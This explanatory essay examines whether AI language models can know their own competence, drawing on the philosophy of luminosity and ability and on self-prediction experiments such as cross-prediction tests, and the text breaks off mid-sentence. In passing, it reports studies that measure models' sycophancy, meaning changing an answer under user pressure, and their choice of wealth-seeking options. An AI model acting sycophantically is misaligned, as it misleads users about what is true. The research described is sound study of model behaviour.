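# Knowing what one can do: self-knowledge of competence as prediction of one's own behavior on unseen inputs

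## Knowing whether one can do a task

Self-knowledge of competence is knowledge of what one can do, such as follow a conversation in French or multiply two three-digit numbers. Philosophers mostly use "self-knowledge" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, latest revision November 2026) uses the term for knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one is feeling, thinking or wanting. Competence does not fit easily under that heading, because knowing that one can do a task means knowing how one's attempts would turn out, including attempts one has not made. The problem is an old one for people, but it is unusually easy to study in language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it piece by piece. An experimenter can ask a model what it would do, then run it to check.

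Suppose someone asks a language model whether it can multiply two three-digit numbers, and it answers "yes". There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs. (Order matters because 482 × 739 and 739 × 482 are different prompts, and a model may get one right and the other wrong.) The model has run on only a few of these pairs.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small language models on multiplication. They ran all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, but judged it intractable to run every three-digit pair and drew 3,000 at random, less than 0.4% of the total. Each model received a bare prompt such as "482 × 739 =" and could produce at most ten tokens (the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes), which left no room for written working. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit products right, and Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6%.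 Production models are better at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations, so these figures don't show what AI in general can do. The small models' ability was patchy, and their accuracy fell as the amount of carrying rose. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on products of one- and two-digit numbers, and when it was wrong its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. Anyone who tried it on a few easy products, or glanced at its answers without checking the digits, would overestimate its ability.

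The "yes" is a claim about outputs, most of which do not exist yet. If "can multiply" means getting at least 95% of the pairs right, the model would have to answer at least 769,500 of them correctly, and a test of 3,000 can show only a small fraction of those answers. By contrast, the truth of the report "I am now processing the number 347" depends on the model's current state, and further multiplication is irrelevant to it.

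*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* gives criteria that help clarify the difference. A model's description of an internal state counts as introspective awareness only if it is accurate, it depends causally on that state, and the causal influence runs inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. A report about 347 can meet these conditions because the state exists and can cause the report. The model's future answer to 482 × 739 cannot cause its present "yes". At best, the weights (the numbers inside the model set by training) that will produce the answer also help produce the "yes", which may then be false even though it comes from the model's own workings.

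Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, discuss a similar example, the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model's training included a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, this fact would not be introspective, because another model with the same data could reach the same conclusion. Without such feedback, it could be introspective. In both cases, whether the statement is true depends on the answers the model would give.

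### Predicting one's own outputs

A system's *policy* is the function it computes from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs. Bolton and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each model's policy assigned a single answer to "482 × 739 =". If a model instead samples its tokens at random, its policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. It might assign 0.6 to the correct answer, 356,198, and spread the rest over wrong answers close to it. In both cases, the policy is defined even for pairs of numbers that nobody has tried.

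*Object-level behavior* is what a system does when it receives an input, such as writing "356,198" after the prompt. Saying "I would get that one right" is a statement about that behavior. An *unseen input* is one on which the system has not run, or whose result the predictor does not have. The 807,000 three-digit pairs outside the sample are unseen because no one has run the system on them. A pair can also be unseen if an experimenter has the result but keeps it from the predictor.

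*Self-prediction* is a system's prediction of some property of its own object-level behavior. An example is a model's reply to "Suppose you were asked for 482 × 739. Would your answer be even or odd?" Binder and colleagues ask a model hypothetical questions like this, run the underlying prompt in a separate context, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. They ask about a property because a model asked to predict its whole output could ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the underlying prompt. However, three-quarters of the products of two three-digit numbers are even, since a product is odd only when both factors are odd, so a model that multiplies well could score 75% by predicting "even" every time. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline of always guessing the most common answer, and count self-prediction that does not beat it as a failure.

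One hypothesis in *Looking Inward* is that a model might do better than the baseline through self-simulation, in which it internally works out what it would output and then determines the property from that result. This is easy to picture for a single product. But a claim to be able to multiply three-digit numbers covers about 810,000 products, and simulating one multiplication only tests the claim for that product.

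A predictor therefore usually has to infer the rest of the range from part of it. Its *generalization error* is its error rate on cases outside the evidence used to build it. Suppose someone studies the 3,000 results, adopts the rule "this model succeeds when there is little carrying", and then finds the rule wrong on 12 of 100 fresh pairs. This gives an estimated generalization error of 12%. The rule may well have a lower error rate on the original 3,000, because it was based on them.

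Predictions can also be probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before any attempt, and separately had them do the tasks. There are two quite different ways to score these estimates.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. *Last Step Matters (2026)* reports poor calibration in AI agents working through long tasks. Halfway through, their average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

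*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(confidence in success > confidence in failure) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Suppose a model gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two products it then gets right, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two it gets wrong. The success has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

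A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit products right. A model with that record that gave every product a 26.5% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its estimates would not distinguish the products it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model with the same record that gave 99% before each success and 98% before each failure would have an AUROC of 1 but be wildly overconfident. *Last Step Matters* notes that recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged if it preserves the order of the estimates, so lowering all of this model's estimates in that way would not affect its score. Answering "can you multiply three-digit numbers?" mainly requires an estimate of the overall success rate, while deciding when to use a calculator requires some ability to distinguish the products the model is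 likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

### Luminous conditions

Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask a stricter question than how good a system's predictions are. They ask whether someone in a certain condition can *always* know that they are in it. Timothy Williamson introduced the term *luminous* for such conditions in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A condition is luminous if, in every case in which one is in it, one is in a position to know that one is in it. Berker explains in *Luminosity Regained* that a "case" is a possible situation together with a particular subject and a particular time. A single possible exception is therefore enough to show that a condition is not luminous.

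"In a position to know" is weaker than "knows". Duncan, in *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, quotes an early explanation of Williamson's, on which being in a position to know something requires more than being physically and psychologically capable of knowing it: "No obstacle must block one's path to knowing". Someone who is in a position to know a thing, and has done what they are in a position to do to decide the matter, knows it. A person absorbed in a football match may fail to notice an ache, but this is not a counterexample to the luminosity of pain, because the person only had to attend to the ache to know about it.

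Whether someone is in a position to know something can depend on what they may do to find out. In *Epistemic cans*, Kearl and Willard-Kyle describe a man named Albert who sits in a windowless study while it rains. He is in a position to know that it is raining if he may walk to a window, but not if he must rely on the evidence he already has. Kearl and Willard-Kyle think that both verdicts are legitimate and that context decides which facts to hold fixed. Others prefer an "austere" reading, which allows only the processing of evidence one already has and seems to be implicit in Williamson's account. If the multiplying model runs all 810,000 products, that could count as a very long stretch of reflection or as the equivalent of walking to the window, and the two descriptions may give different answers about what the model is in a position to know beforehand.

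Most conditions are clearly not luminous. Duncan's examples include being taller than most people and having more than a certain number of hairs, since either can be true of someone who has no way of telling. Even seeing the Grand Canyon is not luminous, because someone who is really seeing it may have reason to suspect a hallucination. There are trivial exceptions. Srinivasan (2013) points out in *Are We Luminous?* that a condition that never obtains is luminous by default. A condition that always obtains may also be luminous.

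The interesting candidates for luminosity were felt states, such as being in pain, feeling cold, or having it look as though something red is ahead. I can be wrong about last night's rain because I learn of it through something else, such as wet pavement, which can have other causes. With a sensation there seems to be no such gap. Many philosophers hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that how a sensation seems and how it is are the same. A room can seem cold and be warm, but if I feel cold, there seems to be no further fact I could be missing. Williamson chose feeling cold as his test case because it looked like as good a candidate as any, then argued that it is not luminous either, because knowledge needs a margin for error. Philosophers still dispute that argument.

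### A system that reads its own memory

A digital computer looks like another possible exception to Williamson's conclusion, because it may not share people's limited powers of discrimination. Someone who warms up slowly over a morning cannot tell how cold they feel at one moment from how cold they feel a millisecond later. Srinivasan, who defends the conclusion, says that Williamson's argument depends on an empirical assumption that we are creatures whose beliefs follow certain dispositions. The argument may therefore not apply to a system built differently.

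In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) imagines a mind of roughly the required sort. A man called Mr Davis has a brain state that is both his feeling cold and his belief that he feels cold. No part of his brain has to track another, so the belief ends when the feeling does and is never false.

Something similar is routine in a computer. A memory location that holds 347 in binary contains 101011011, and a program that reads it gets back those nine digits. 347 does not shade gradually into 348, and the program can compare the two bit by bit. If the program's record of the number is an exact copy or the number itself, the program seems able to detect that the location holds 347 whenever it does. Applying the philosophical debate to computers extends it, since its own cases are people. It also treats a correct internal record as at least a stand-in for belief, which some philosophers would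 not grant.

Luminosity also does not describe how language models behave at present. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was high or low. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences. A language model may be unable to report a value held in the memory of the computer it runs on. Song and colleagues also doubt that direct access to the value of a single neuron would count as introspection, since such a state seems too low-level. However, luminosity requires only that one be in a position to know one's state, not that one introspect in any rich sense.

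Suppose a system could read every weight and every intermediate value in its own memory, without error and at any time, which is more than any current model can do. Its report "I am now processing the number 347" would be about as safe as a report can be. But "I can multiply three-digit numbers" is a claim about its answers to 810,000 problems and how many of them are right, even though the weights in memory determine each answer. Can the system be competent, meaning that it succeeds often enough over a stated range of inputs, and still not be in a position to know it?

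## What competence is and how an agent learns of its own

*Competence* means succeeding at a stated rate or better, on inputs drawn from a stated range, under stated conditions. A claim to be competent therefore has three settings. The threshold θ (theta) is the lowest success rate that will do. The distribution D gives the range of inputs and how often each one comes up. The conditions c include the wording of the prompt, the space for written working and any tools to hand. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the system gets input x right under c. Its overall success rate is then

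R(D, c) = Σₓ D(x) · p_c(x)

where the sum runs over every input in the range. The system is competent if and only if R(D, c) ≥ θ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each p_c(x) is 0 or 1, and when D treats all inputs alike, R is just the share it gets right.

This is close to definitions already in use. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between language models, requires a model's average performance over questions and prompts to be well above a baseline and to remain so when the wording changes slightly. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defends a "success view", on which a person has an ability if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which they intend to. The formula above uses inputs in place of Jaster's situations and leaves out the intention.

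Two models with the same average reliability can fail in different ways. One might have a 95% chance of getting each of the 810,000 three-digit products right, while another might always get 769,500 of them right and always fail on the other 40,500. Both have R = 95%, but asking again helps only with the first. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) avoids averaging over problems by applying its threshold to each one separately, so a model can be capable of one product and incapable of another. A threshold on the average suits the question "can you multiply three-digit numbers?", which is about the whole range.

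The same system can pass or fail depending on the settings. If Qwen3.5-2B's true rate on three-digit products is the 26.5% it scored, "I can multiply three-digit numbers" is true of it at θ = 25% and false at θ = 50%. At θ = 60% it can multiply one- and two-digit numbers, where it scored 66.6%, but not three-digit ones. If half its questions came from each range, its overall rate would be about 46.6%. These figures are all for a bare prompt and a ten-token limit. The same weights might do far better with room for written working, or with a calculator.

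People rarely state θ, D or c when they say "I can do it". Jaster thinks context supplies them, which seems right. A pocket calculator that got one product in twenty wrong would be useless, but a person who was just as accurate doing them mentally would be impressive. What counts as a success can vary too. Near misses like Qwen3.5-2B's might be good enough for estimating the cost of a carpet. Jaster allows for this by giving each performance a value between 0 and 1, and notes that we sometimes care about the average performance, sometimes about the best (for a pianist) and sometimes about the worst (for an emergency doctor).

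### General and specific abilities

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the *specific* ability to serve. An equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racquet lacks the specific ability but keeps the *general* one. A general ability can also survive an internal obstacle, so someone with a broken leg keeps the general ability to ride a bicycle.

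In the formula, specific and general ability differ mostly in c. For specific ability, c is the current conditions and D is narrowed to the task at hand, while general ability concerns conditions that may not hold at the moment. A model that multiplies almost perfectly when it has room to write out its working still has that general ability during a ten-token test, though it may lack the specific ability to give the answer there. Philosophers disagree about which kind is more basic. Some define a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity, and others define a general ability as a pattern of specific ones.

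General abilities can also be narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a player who can serve only in light wind, on a good court, with no distractions. She has a general ability even when she is at home, but it covers few circumstances. A model that could multiply when the prompt used "×" but not when it used "times" would have a similarly narrow ability.

### Flukes, tendencies and know-how

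A single success does not show competence. Anthony Kenny's example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. In a weak sense of "able", anyone is able to do whatever they in fact do, such as roll a six, but that sense is no help in predicting the next throw. A single failure does not show incompetence either, since good golfers miss easy putts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies the same caution to language models, which may fail an item because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

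A *tendency* is the rate at which a system shows some behavior in a kind of situation, whether or not the behavior counts as success. Competence adds a standard of correctness. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter also distinguish abilities from mere tendencies on the grounds that abilities seem to put the agent in control. Someone who blushes at every compliment, for example, has a reliable tendency but not much of an ability. The formula doesn't require control, so it can give odd results. If θ is 70%, a system that always replies "even" counts as competent at telling odd products from even ones, because it is right 75% of the time. The baseline in *The Master Key Hypothesis* prevents this, and θ should likewise be set well above what a constant answer would score.

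Knowing how to do something is different from being competent at it. Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, borrows an example from John Bengson and Marc Moffett. The Olympic skater Irina Slutskaya knows exactly what one ought to do to perform a quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air, but she cannot do it. Brogaard also describes Tim, a philosophy professor who studies two books on skiing and then finds on the slope that he doesn't know how to ski. The first example suggests that know-how doesn't require ability and the second suggests that it does, a question philosophers have argued over for decades. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (Or Could Have Been) Able*, ties know-how to abilities that one has or could have had, which would cover the skater. Competence does require ability, so Slutskaya is not competent at quintuple salchows. Likewise, a language model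 that explains long multiplication perfectly but then gets the digits wrong is not competent at long multiplication.

Competence is not a present internal state either, although it depends on one. Two exact copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same success rate over the same D under the same c. But the weights alone do not determine which answers are right.

### Some awkward cases

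A model that gets 26.5% of products right will get four random ones right in a row about once in 200 tries (0.265⁴ ≈ 0.005). An observer who saw only those four answers might well call it competent. Under the formula, the model is still not competent, because R depends on all the inputs in D, not just those four.

A system that succeeds only when told to work step by step is competent under conditions that include the instruction and incompetent under conditions that leave it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it. There is a limit to how much help the conditions c can contain. To work out 482 × 739, one can add 337,400, 14,460 and 4,338. If the user supplies those three numbers, the model only has to add. An instruction to work step by step supplies no arithmetic,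 so it seems fair to credit the model with the result. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, separates such cases by measuring success on a task with no help, with correct answers to the subtasks it depends on, and with wrong answers to them.

*A system that can but refuses.* *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) allows that a group may be able to bring something about and still not choose to. The same is true on Jaster's view, because situations in which the agent has no intention to act do not count. To apply the formula, one has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20% of products and gets 96% of the others right. If refusals count as failures, its rate is 76.8%. If only attempted products count, the rate is 96%, but the model may have refused the hard ones. It is better to ask how often the model would be right if it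 attempted everything. If it would get half of the refused products right, that rate is 86.8%, which is below a 95% threshold.

Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red candies, which remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to make that choice. Many philosophers conclude that he is unable to take one. A model that refuses a task under every possible prompt may be more like this man than like someone who could do the task but declines.

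A system that succeeds 94.9% of the time is not competent when θ is 95%. Over 810,000 products it gets 768,690 right, 810 fewer than it needs. For almost any practical purpose it is as good as a system that just passes. The sharp line comes from the choice of θ and not from anything in the system. But once someone has chosen θ, the system is either competent or not, and to know which, it would have to know its own success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

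### What the output would be, and whether it is right

A prediction of success contains two predictions. One is about what the system would output, and the other is about whether that output is correct. If π_c(y | x) is the probability that the system's policy gives to output y on input x, and correct(x, y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

p_c(x) = Σ_y π_c(y | x) · correct(x, y)

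Competence depends on both the system's policy π and a standard of correctness that is usually set outside the system. Suppose a model always answers "Who is the prime minister?" with the same name, and can predict with certainty that it will. If that person resigns overnight, the model loses its competence at that question even though its weights have not changed. It could not detect this loss from knowledge of its own workings, even if that knowledge were complete.

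Even in arithmetic, where the correct answers don't change, an agent can predict what it will answer without correctly predicting whether it will be right. A model might correctly predict that it would answer "356,188" to 482 × 739 and wrongly predict that this answer would be correct. Conversely, I can be confident of getting a sum right before I have any idea what the answer is, because I usually get such sums right.

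Self-simulation may therefore let a system predict its answer, but the system must then judge whether that answer is correct. Some answers, such as the solution to a sudoku, are easier to check than to find. The difference is smaller for multiplication, and a model that carries digits wrongly may repeat the mistake when it checks its work.

### Kripke's "quus"

Past results are the obvious evidence of competence, but any set of past results fits many policies. Saul Kripke gave the best-known illustration in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that I have done many additions in my life, but never one with a number as large as 57. Someone now asks me for 68 + 57, and I answer 125. A sceptic suggests that this is a mistake, because by "plus" I have always meant a different function, *quus*, which Kripke writes ⊕:

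x ⊕ y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum I have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If I meant quus, I should now answer 5 to be consistent with my past use.

The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to find a fact about me that makes it false. My past answers fit both functions. Saying that I was following a rule, such as counting out two heaps together, doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. I might reply that I was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that my dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they settle what I *would* say, not what I *should* say. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what I meant.

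One part of this applies directly to competence, namely that a finite record of correct answers does not logically determine how an agent will answer untried questions. A model that had correctly multiplied 3,000 pairs of three-digit numbers could, without contradiction, answer 5 for each of the other 807,000 pairs.

The claim about meaning does not carry over so easily. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, there is a fact about whether it would answer 125 or 5 to "68 + 57 =", and anyone can find out by running it. Kripke extends his doubts to machines, since a machine can break down and something has to determine which outputs are malfunctions. But a definition of competence needs only the outputs the machine would give under c and a standard to mark them by. Kripke's sceptic could still ask what makes addition the standard, that is, what the questioner meant by "+".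 This problem is about the question, and it would arise even for a flawless calculator.

Past results can still be good evidence of competence, despite the quus example. Quus goes unnoticed there because every earlier sum used only numbers below 57. Among pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, only 32.5% have both numbers below 57. If a system computed quus and someone tested it on ten pairs drawn at random from that range, the chance of seeing no wrong answer would be about 1 in 76,000. Random samples put statistical bounds on a system's success rate, though they never identify its policy. The problem arises when a system has seen only small numbers and has to predict how it would do on large ones.

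### How agents learn what they can do

People know a great deal about their own abilities. I know I can climb the stairs and cannot run a mile in four minutes. In *Abilities and the Epistemology of Ordinary Modality*, Vetter (2024) argues that the leading theories of how we know what is possible fail to explain this sort of knowledge. In *Ability and epistemology*, a set of seminar notes, Mandelkern (2024) reviews Vetter's arguments and disputes several of them.

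Perhaps we simply see what we can do. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word *affordances* for the actions that things make possible, such as grasping a mug. People are good at perceiving some of them. *Affordance Realization in Climbing* describes a study by Warren in which young adults of different sizes accurately judged when a stair was too high to step up without using their hands. The limit was about 88% of their leg length.

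Vetter has two main objections. The first is that singing and counting need no object, so there is nothing to look at. The second is that the explanation seems backwards, since a tree looks climbable to me partly because I know how well I climb. Mandelkern replies that I might see that the tree is climbable in general without seeing that it is climbable by me. That may be right, but then I haven't learned about my own ability from perception.

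Another idea is that we learn what we can do by asking what would happen if we tried. On the simple conditional analysis, I can do something if and only if I would do it if I tried, so I can learn my abilities just by imagining what would happen if I tried. The hypothetical questions that experimenters put to language models have a similar form. Lehrer's candy example raises a problem for this account. The man may know that he would succeed if he tried, but he also needs to know whether he *can* try, which is itself knowledge of an ability. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace similarly object that conditional theories of what abilities are take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. Vetter adds that children understand talk of abilities before they can reason explicitly about what would have happened.

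Mandelkern is less worried. He finds Lehrer's case odd and its verdict controversial, and suggests that knowledge of a few basic abilities could come first. Children might also master conditionals about their own actions before other conditionals. I find this plausible, but it doesn't explain how someone knows their basic abilities.

The most familiar way to learn that one can do something is by induction from having done it before. Vetter thinks a single success cannot reveal control because it may be a fluke, as with the darts player. Mandelkern asks why several successes could not. Vetter answers that repetition isn't enough either, since someone might blush regularly or keep winning lotteries. She thinks people learn their abilities from repeated success together with a feeling of starting and guiding the action. In *An Agency-Based Epistemology of Modality*, she contrasts a leg that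 kicks because a doctor taps the knee with a leg that one kicks idly while sitting on a bench. The movement may be identical, but only the idle kick feels like something one is doing.

Mandelkern thinks this is a bit circular, like saying that we know about the external world by experiencing it. He also asks why trying and succeeding should be good evidence of ability unless something like the conditional analysis is true. He points out that people know about abilities they have never used, and about inabilities, such as not being able to run a four-minute mile. Related performances might explain some of this knowledge. Carter, in *Exercising Abilities*, describes a pole-vaulter who clears 13 feet when he only needed to show that he could clear 10, and whose coach has no reason to ask for the lower jump. Inferring the easier ability from the harder one is safe in pole-vaulting, but weaker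 for a model with patchy skills, which may get a hard multiplication problem right and an easier one wrong.

A deeper problem for induction is how it gets started. If my only evidence that I can whistle is the times I have whistled on purpose, then I have no evidence before the first time. *Knowing what you can do* (2026), published in *Synthese*, proposes that the first evidence comes from things we do unintentionally while the ability is still developing, especially through exploration and imitation. A child who blows air through her lips in different ways, or copies the shape of her father's mouth, may whistle a note without intending to, which gives her something to learn from before her first intentional whistle. The paper then offers a three-stage theory of how such evidence leads to knowledge of robust abilities, which are those that hold up across circumstances.

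Research on infants makes the starting point believable. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* (Gliga, 2018) cites evidence that infants move more, and more variably, when they can learn something about their bodies or the world. But as the title suggests, it is hard to tell exploration from the noise of an immature motor system.

A bigger worry is that an accidental note looks just like a fluke. Kikkert's *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* distinguishes control over a particular performance from being able to perform in a variety of circumstances. The child's first note is evidence of neither, and shows only that her lips can make the sound. The later stages of the exploration account must therefore explain how she learns that she controls the sound, and they may have to rely on repeated success or the feeling of agency, both of which face objections.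 The account also does little to explain how I know that I can't run a four-minute mile, which I have never tried.

Adults also do not always explore in a way that could correct their judgment. In *Effectiveness of adults’ spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways*, this happened even though people sensibly practiced most on doorways close to the narrowest they could fit through, or slightly wider.

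One common way of training language models loosely resembles exploration. A model produces many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The early successes may be little more than lucky guesses, like the child's first note. But the child hears the note and can remember it, whereas training changes the model's policy, and may make the model better at multiplication without making it better at predicting its own answers.

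## Whether a model predicts its own outputs better than another model can

A model can predict its own output correctly without using any information about itself. Binder and colleagues point out that many models would correctly give 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4. A model asked whether its own answer would end in 6 could therefore answer yes just by working out the product.

An experimenter can test whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own outputs by asking a second model to make the same predictions about the first. This is called *cross-prediction*. If the first model does better than a second model with the same evidence and resources, it seems to have *privileged access*, meaning it can use information about itself that the second model cannot. People seem to have something like this with their own thoughts. A student worrying in class about her sick grandmother knows what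 she is thinking about, and nobody else in the room does.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of comparison for predictions of whether an answer would be correct, and the results were mixed but generally positive. Most later work builds on the version in *Looking Inward*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### The cross-prediction test

Suppose the target is Llama 3.1 70B. The experimenters first run it at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) on ordinary prompts, such as a list of animals to continue. A program then extracts some property from each output. If Llama continues the list with "bear", for example, the second character is "e". The experimenters then put the same prompt inside a hypothetical question and ask what the second character of the response would be if someone gave Llama that list. The correct answer is "e". In other questions, the experimenters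 ask whether the output would be an even number, whether it would start with a vowel, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

Binder and colleagues fine-tune Llama (train it further) on 30,000 of these questions with their correct answers. They then fine-tune GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's behavior. The questions still say "you", so GPT-4o in effect learns to answer as if it were Llama. Fine-tuning slightly changes how Llama behaves on ordinary prompts, so they train GPT-4o on the fine-tuned Llama's behavior, which is also what it has to predict in the test. If anything, this match should help GPT-4o.

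The questions come from twelve datasets, six for training and six held out for the test, and cover the same properties in both. For example, a model might be trained on questions about the second character of completions of Wikipedia sentences, then tested on the second character of the next animal in a list. The test therefore shows whether a model can predict familiar properties on unfamiliar prompts, but not whether it could predict a new kind of property.

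Neither model may write out its reasoning before answering. Otherwise, Llama could write down the animal it would name and read off the second letter, which would be no harder than spelling. Both models must also beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

Finally, the experimenters swap the roles, so that GPT-4o is the target and Llama is the outsider. If they ran the test in only one direction, the winner might just be better at predicting any model.

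### What Binder and colleagues found

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as the baseline. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own outputs more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% when GPT-4o predicted Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. Even Llama 70B and GPT-4o were wrong about themselves roughly half the time, on questions as simple as the second letter of a word they were about to write.

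GPT-4o's limited accuracy in predicting Llama's behavior does not seem to come from having too few examples. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data, its accuracy barely rose after 10,000 examples and leveled off at 35.2%.

They also sampled outputs at temperature 1, where a model's choices vary. If a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. For Llama on this task, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. Training GPT-4o on Llama's outputs only brought the gap down to 21.3. Llama's improvement is a bit surprising, since the training data contained only its most probable outputs and didn't show how often it would choose anything else.

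In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the examples. On prompts where GPT-4o's own answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

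Even with this method, models could not beat the baseline when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. Training also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge or help a model coordinate with copies of itself.

The advantage also did not extend to sycophancy, which here means the tendency to change an answer because the user hints at a different one or asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so both models had learned something about when Llama changes its answer.

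### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with a model that has to predict the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". A language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. The middle layers might compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers might then extract the "u". The model writes only the final answer.

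This would explain the failure on long outputs. A movie review has hundreds of tokens, and the model chooses each one based on all those before it. To simulate the review, the model would have to run through all its layers hundreds of times, but it has to begin its prediction after a single run. The number of layers limits how far ahead the mechanism can reach. This also fits one of the trained GPT-4o's failures on short outputs, where it had trouble predicting the third word it would write.

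Still, this is weak evidence for self-simulation. Most ways of predicting an output probably become less accurate as the output gets longer. A model might also write positive reviews so consistently that it is hard to predict them better than by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers presented self-simulation as speculation and did not look inside the models for it.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is A. All the training examples described the original model, but its behavior drifted during training despite a penalty meant to limit this. Where the old and new behavior called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 79% of the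 time on the hint questions, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. This resembles the result with GPT-4o and Claude's answers, but here the training data favored predictions that fit the old behavior.

They then copied internal activity from one prompt into another, one layer and position at a time. If the model uses the same internal steps to answer a question and to predict its answer, a copy that shifts the answer should also shift the prediction. The shifts in answers and predictions were strongly correlated (r = 0.89). In a model trained without the penalty, whose predictions did not favor its new behavior, the correlation was 0.527. I think this is the best evidence so far that something like self-simulation happens, but it comes from a model trained for the task, on multiple-choice questions with answers short enough to produce in a single run.

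In other experiments, models could have simulated their answer but apparently did not. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school-level math problem whose answer was 623. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Yet both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer. If either had simulated its response to the altered problem, it should have arrived at 622 and noticed that its answer had changed. Perhaps, though, being asked for a prediction drew the models' attention to the statement and made them less likely to be misled by it.

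In another of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a small programming problem would call a built-in function such as max(). It said it expected this because max() is the usual way to solve such a problem. The code called such a function in one of five samples. The model's reasoning is a sensible guess about programmers in general, and any other model could have made it.

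### Access or similarity

GPT-4o differs from Llama in training data, size and many other respects, and it may predict Llama worse than Llama predicts itself simply because of these differences. If so, a third model nearly identical to Llama would predict Llama about as well as Llama does. Swapping the roles doesn't remove the problem, because the two models are just as different when Llama predicts GPT-4o.

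Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, none of which had extra training in self-prediction. Some of the models were closely related, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random initialization.

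One of their experiments used pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". There are two ways to find out which sentence a model prefers. The direct way is to compare the probabilities it assigns to them:

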